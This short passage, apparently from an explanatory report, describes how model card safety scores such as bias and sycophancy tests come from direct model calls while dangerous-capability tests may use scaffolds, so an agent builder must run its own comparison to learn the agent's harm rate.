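Gringras reports that model card scores on ordinary safety benchmarks, such as tests of bias and sycophancy, still come from direct calls to the model. A developer may therefore measure dangerous capabilities with extra computation or a strong scaffold, but everyday safety with no scaffold. A company that builds a planning agent on that model can't work out the agent's harm rate from either result, so it has to run its own comparison.
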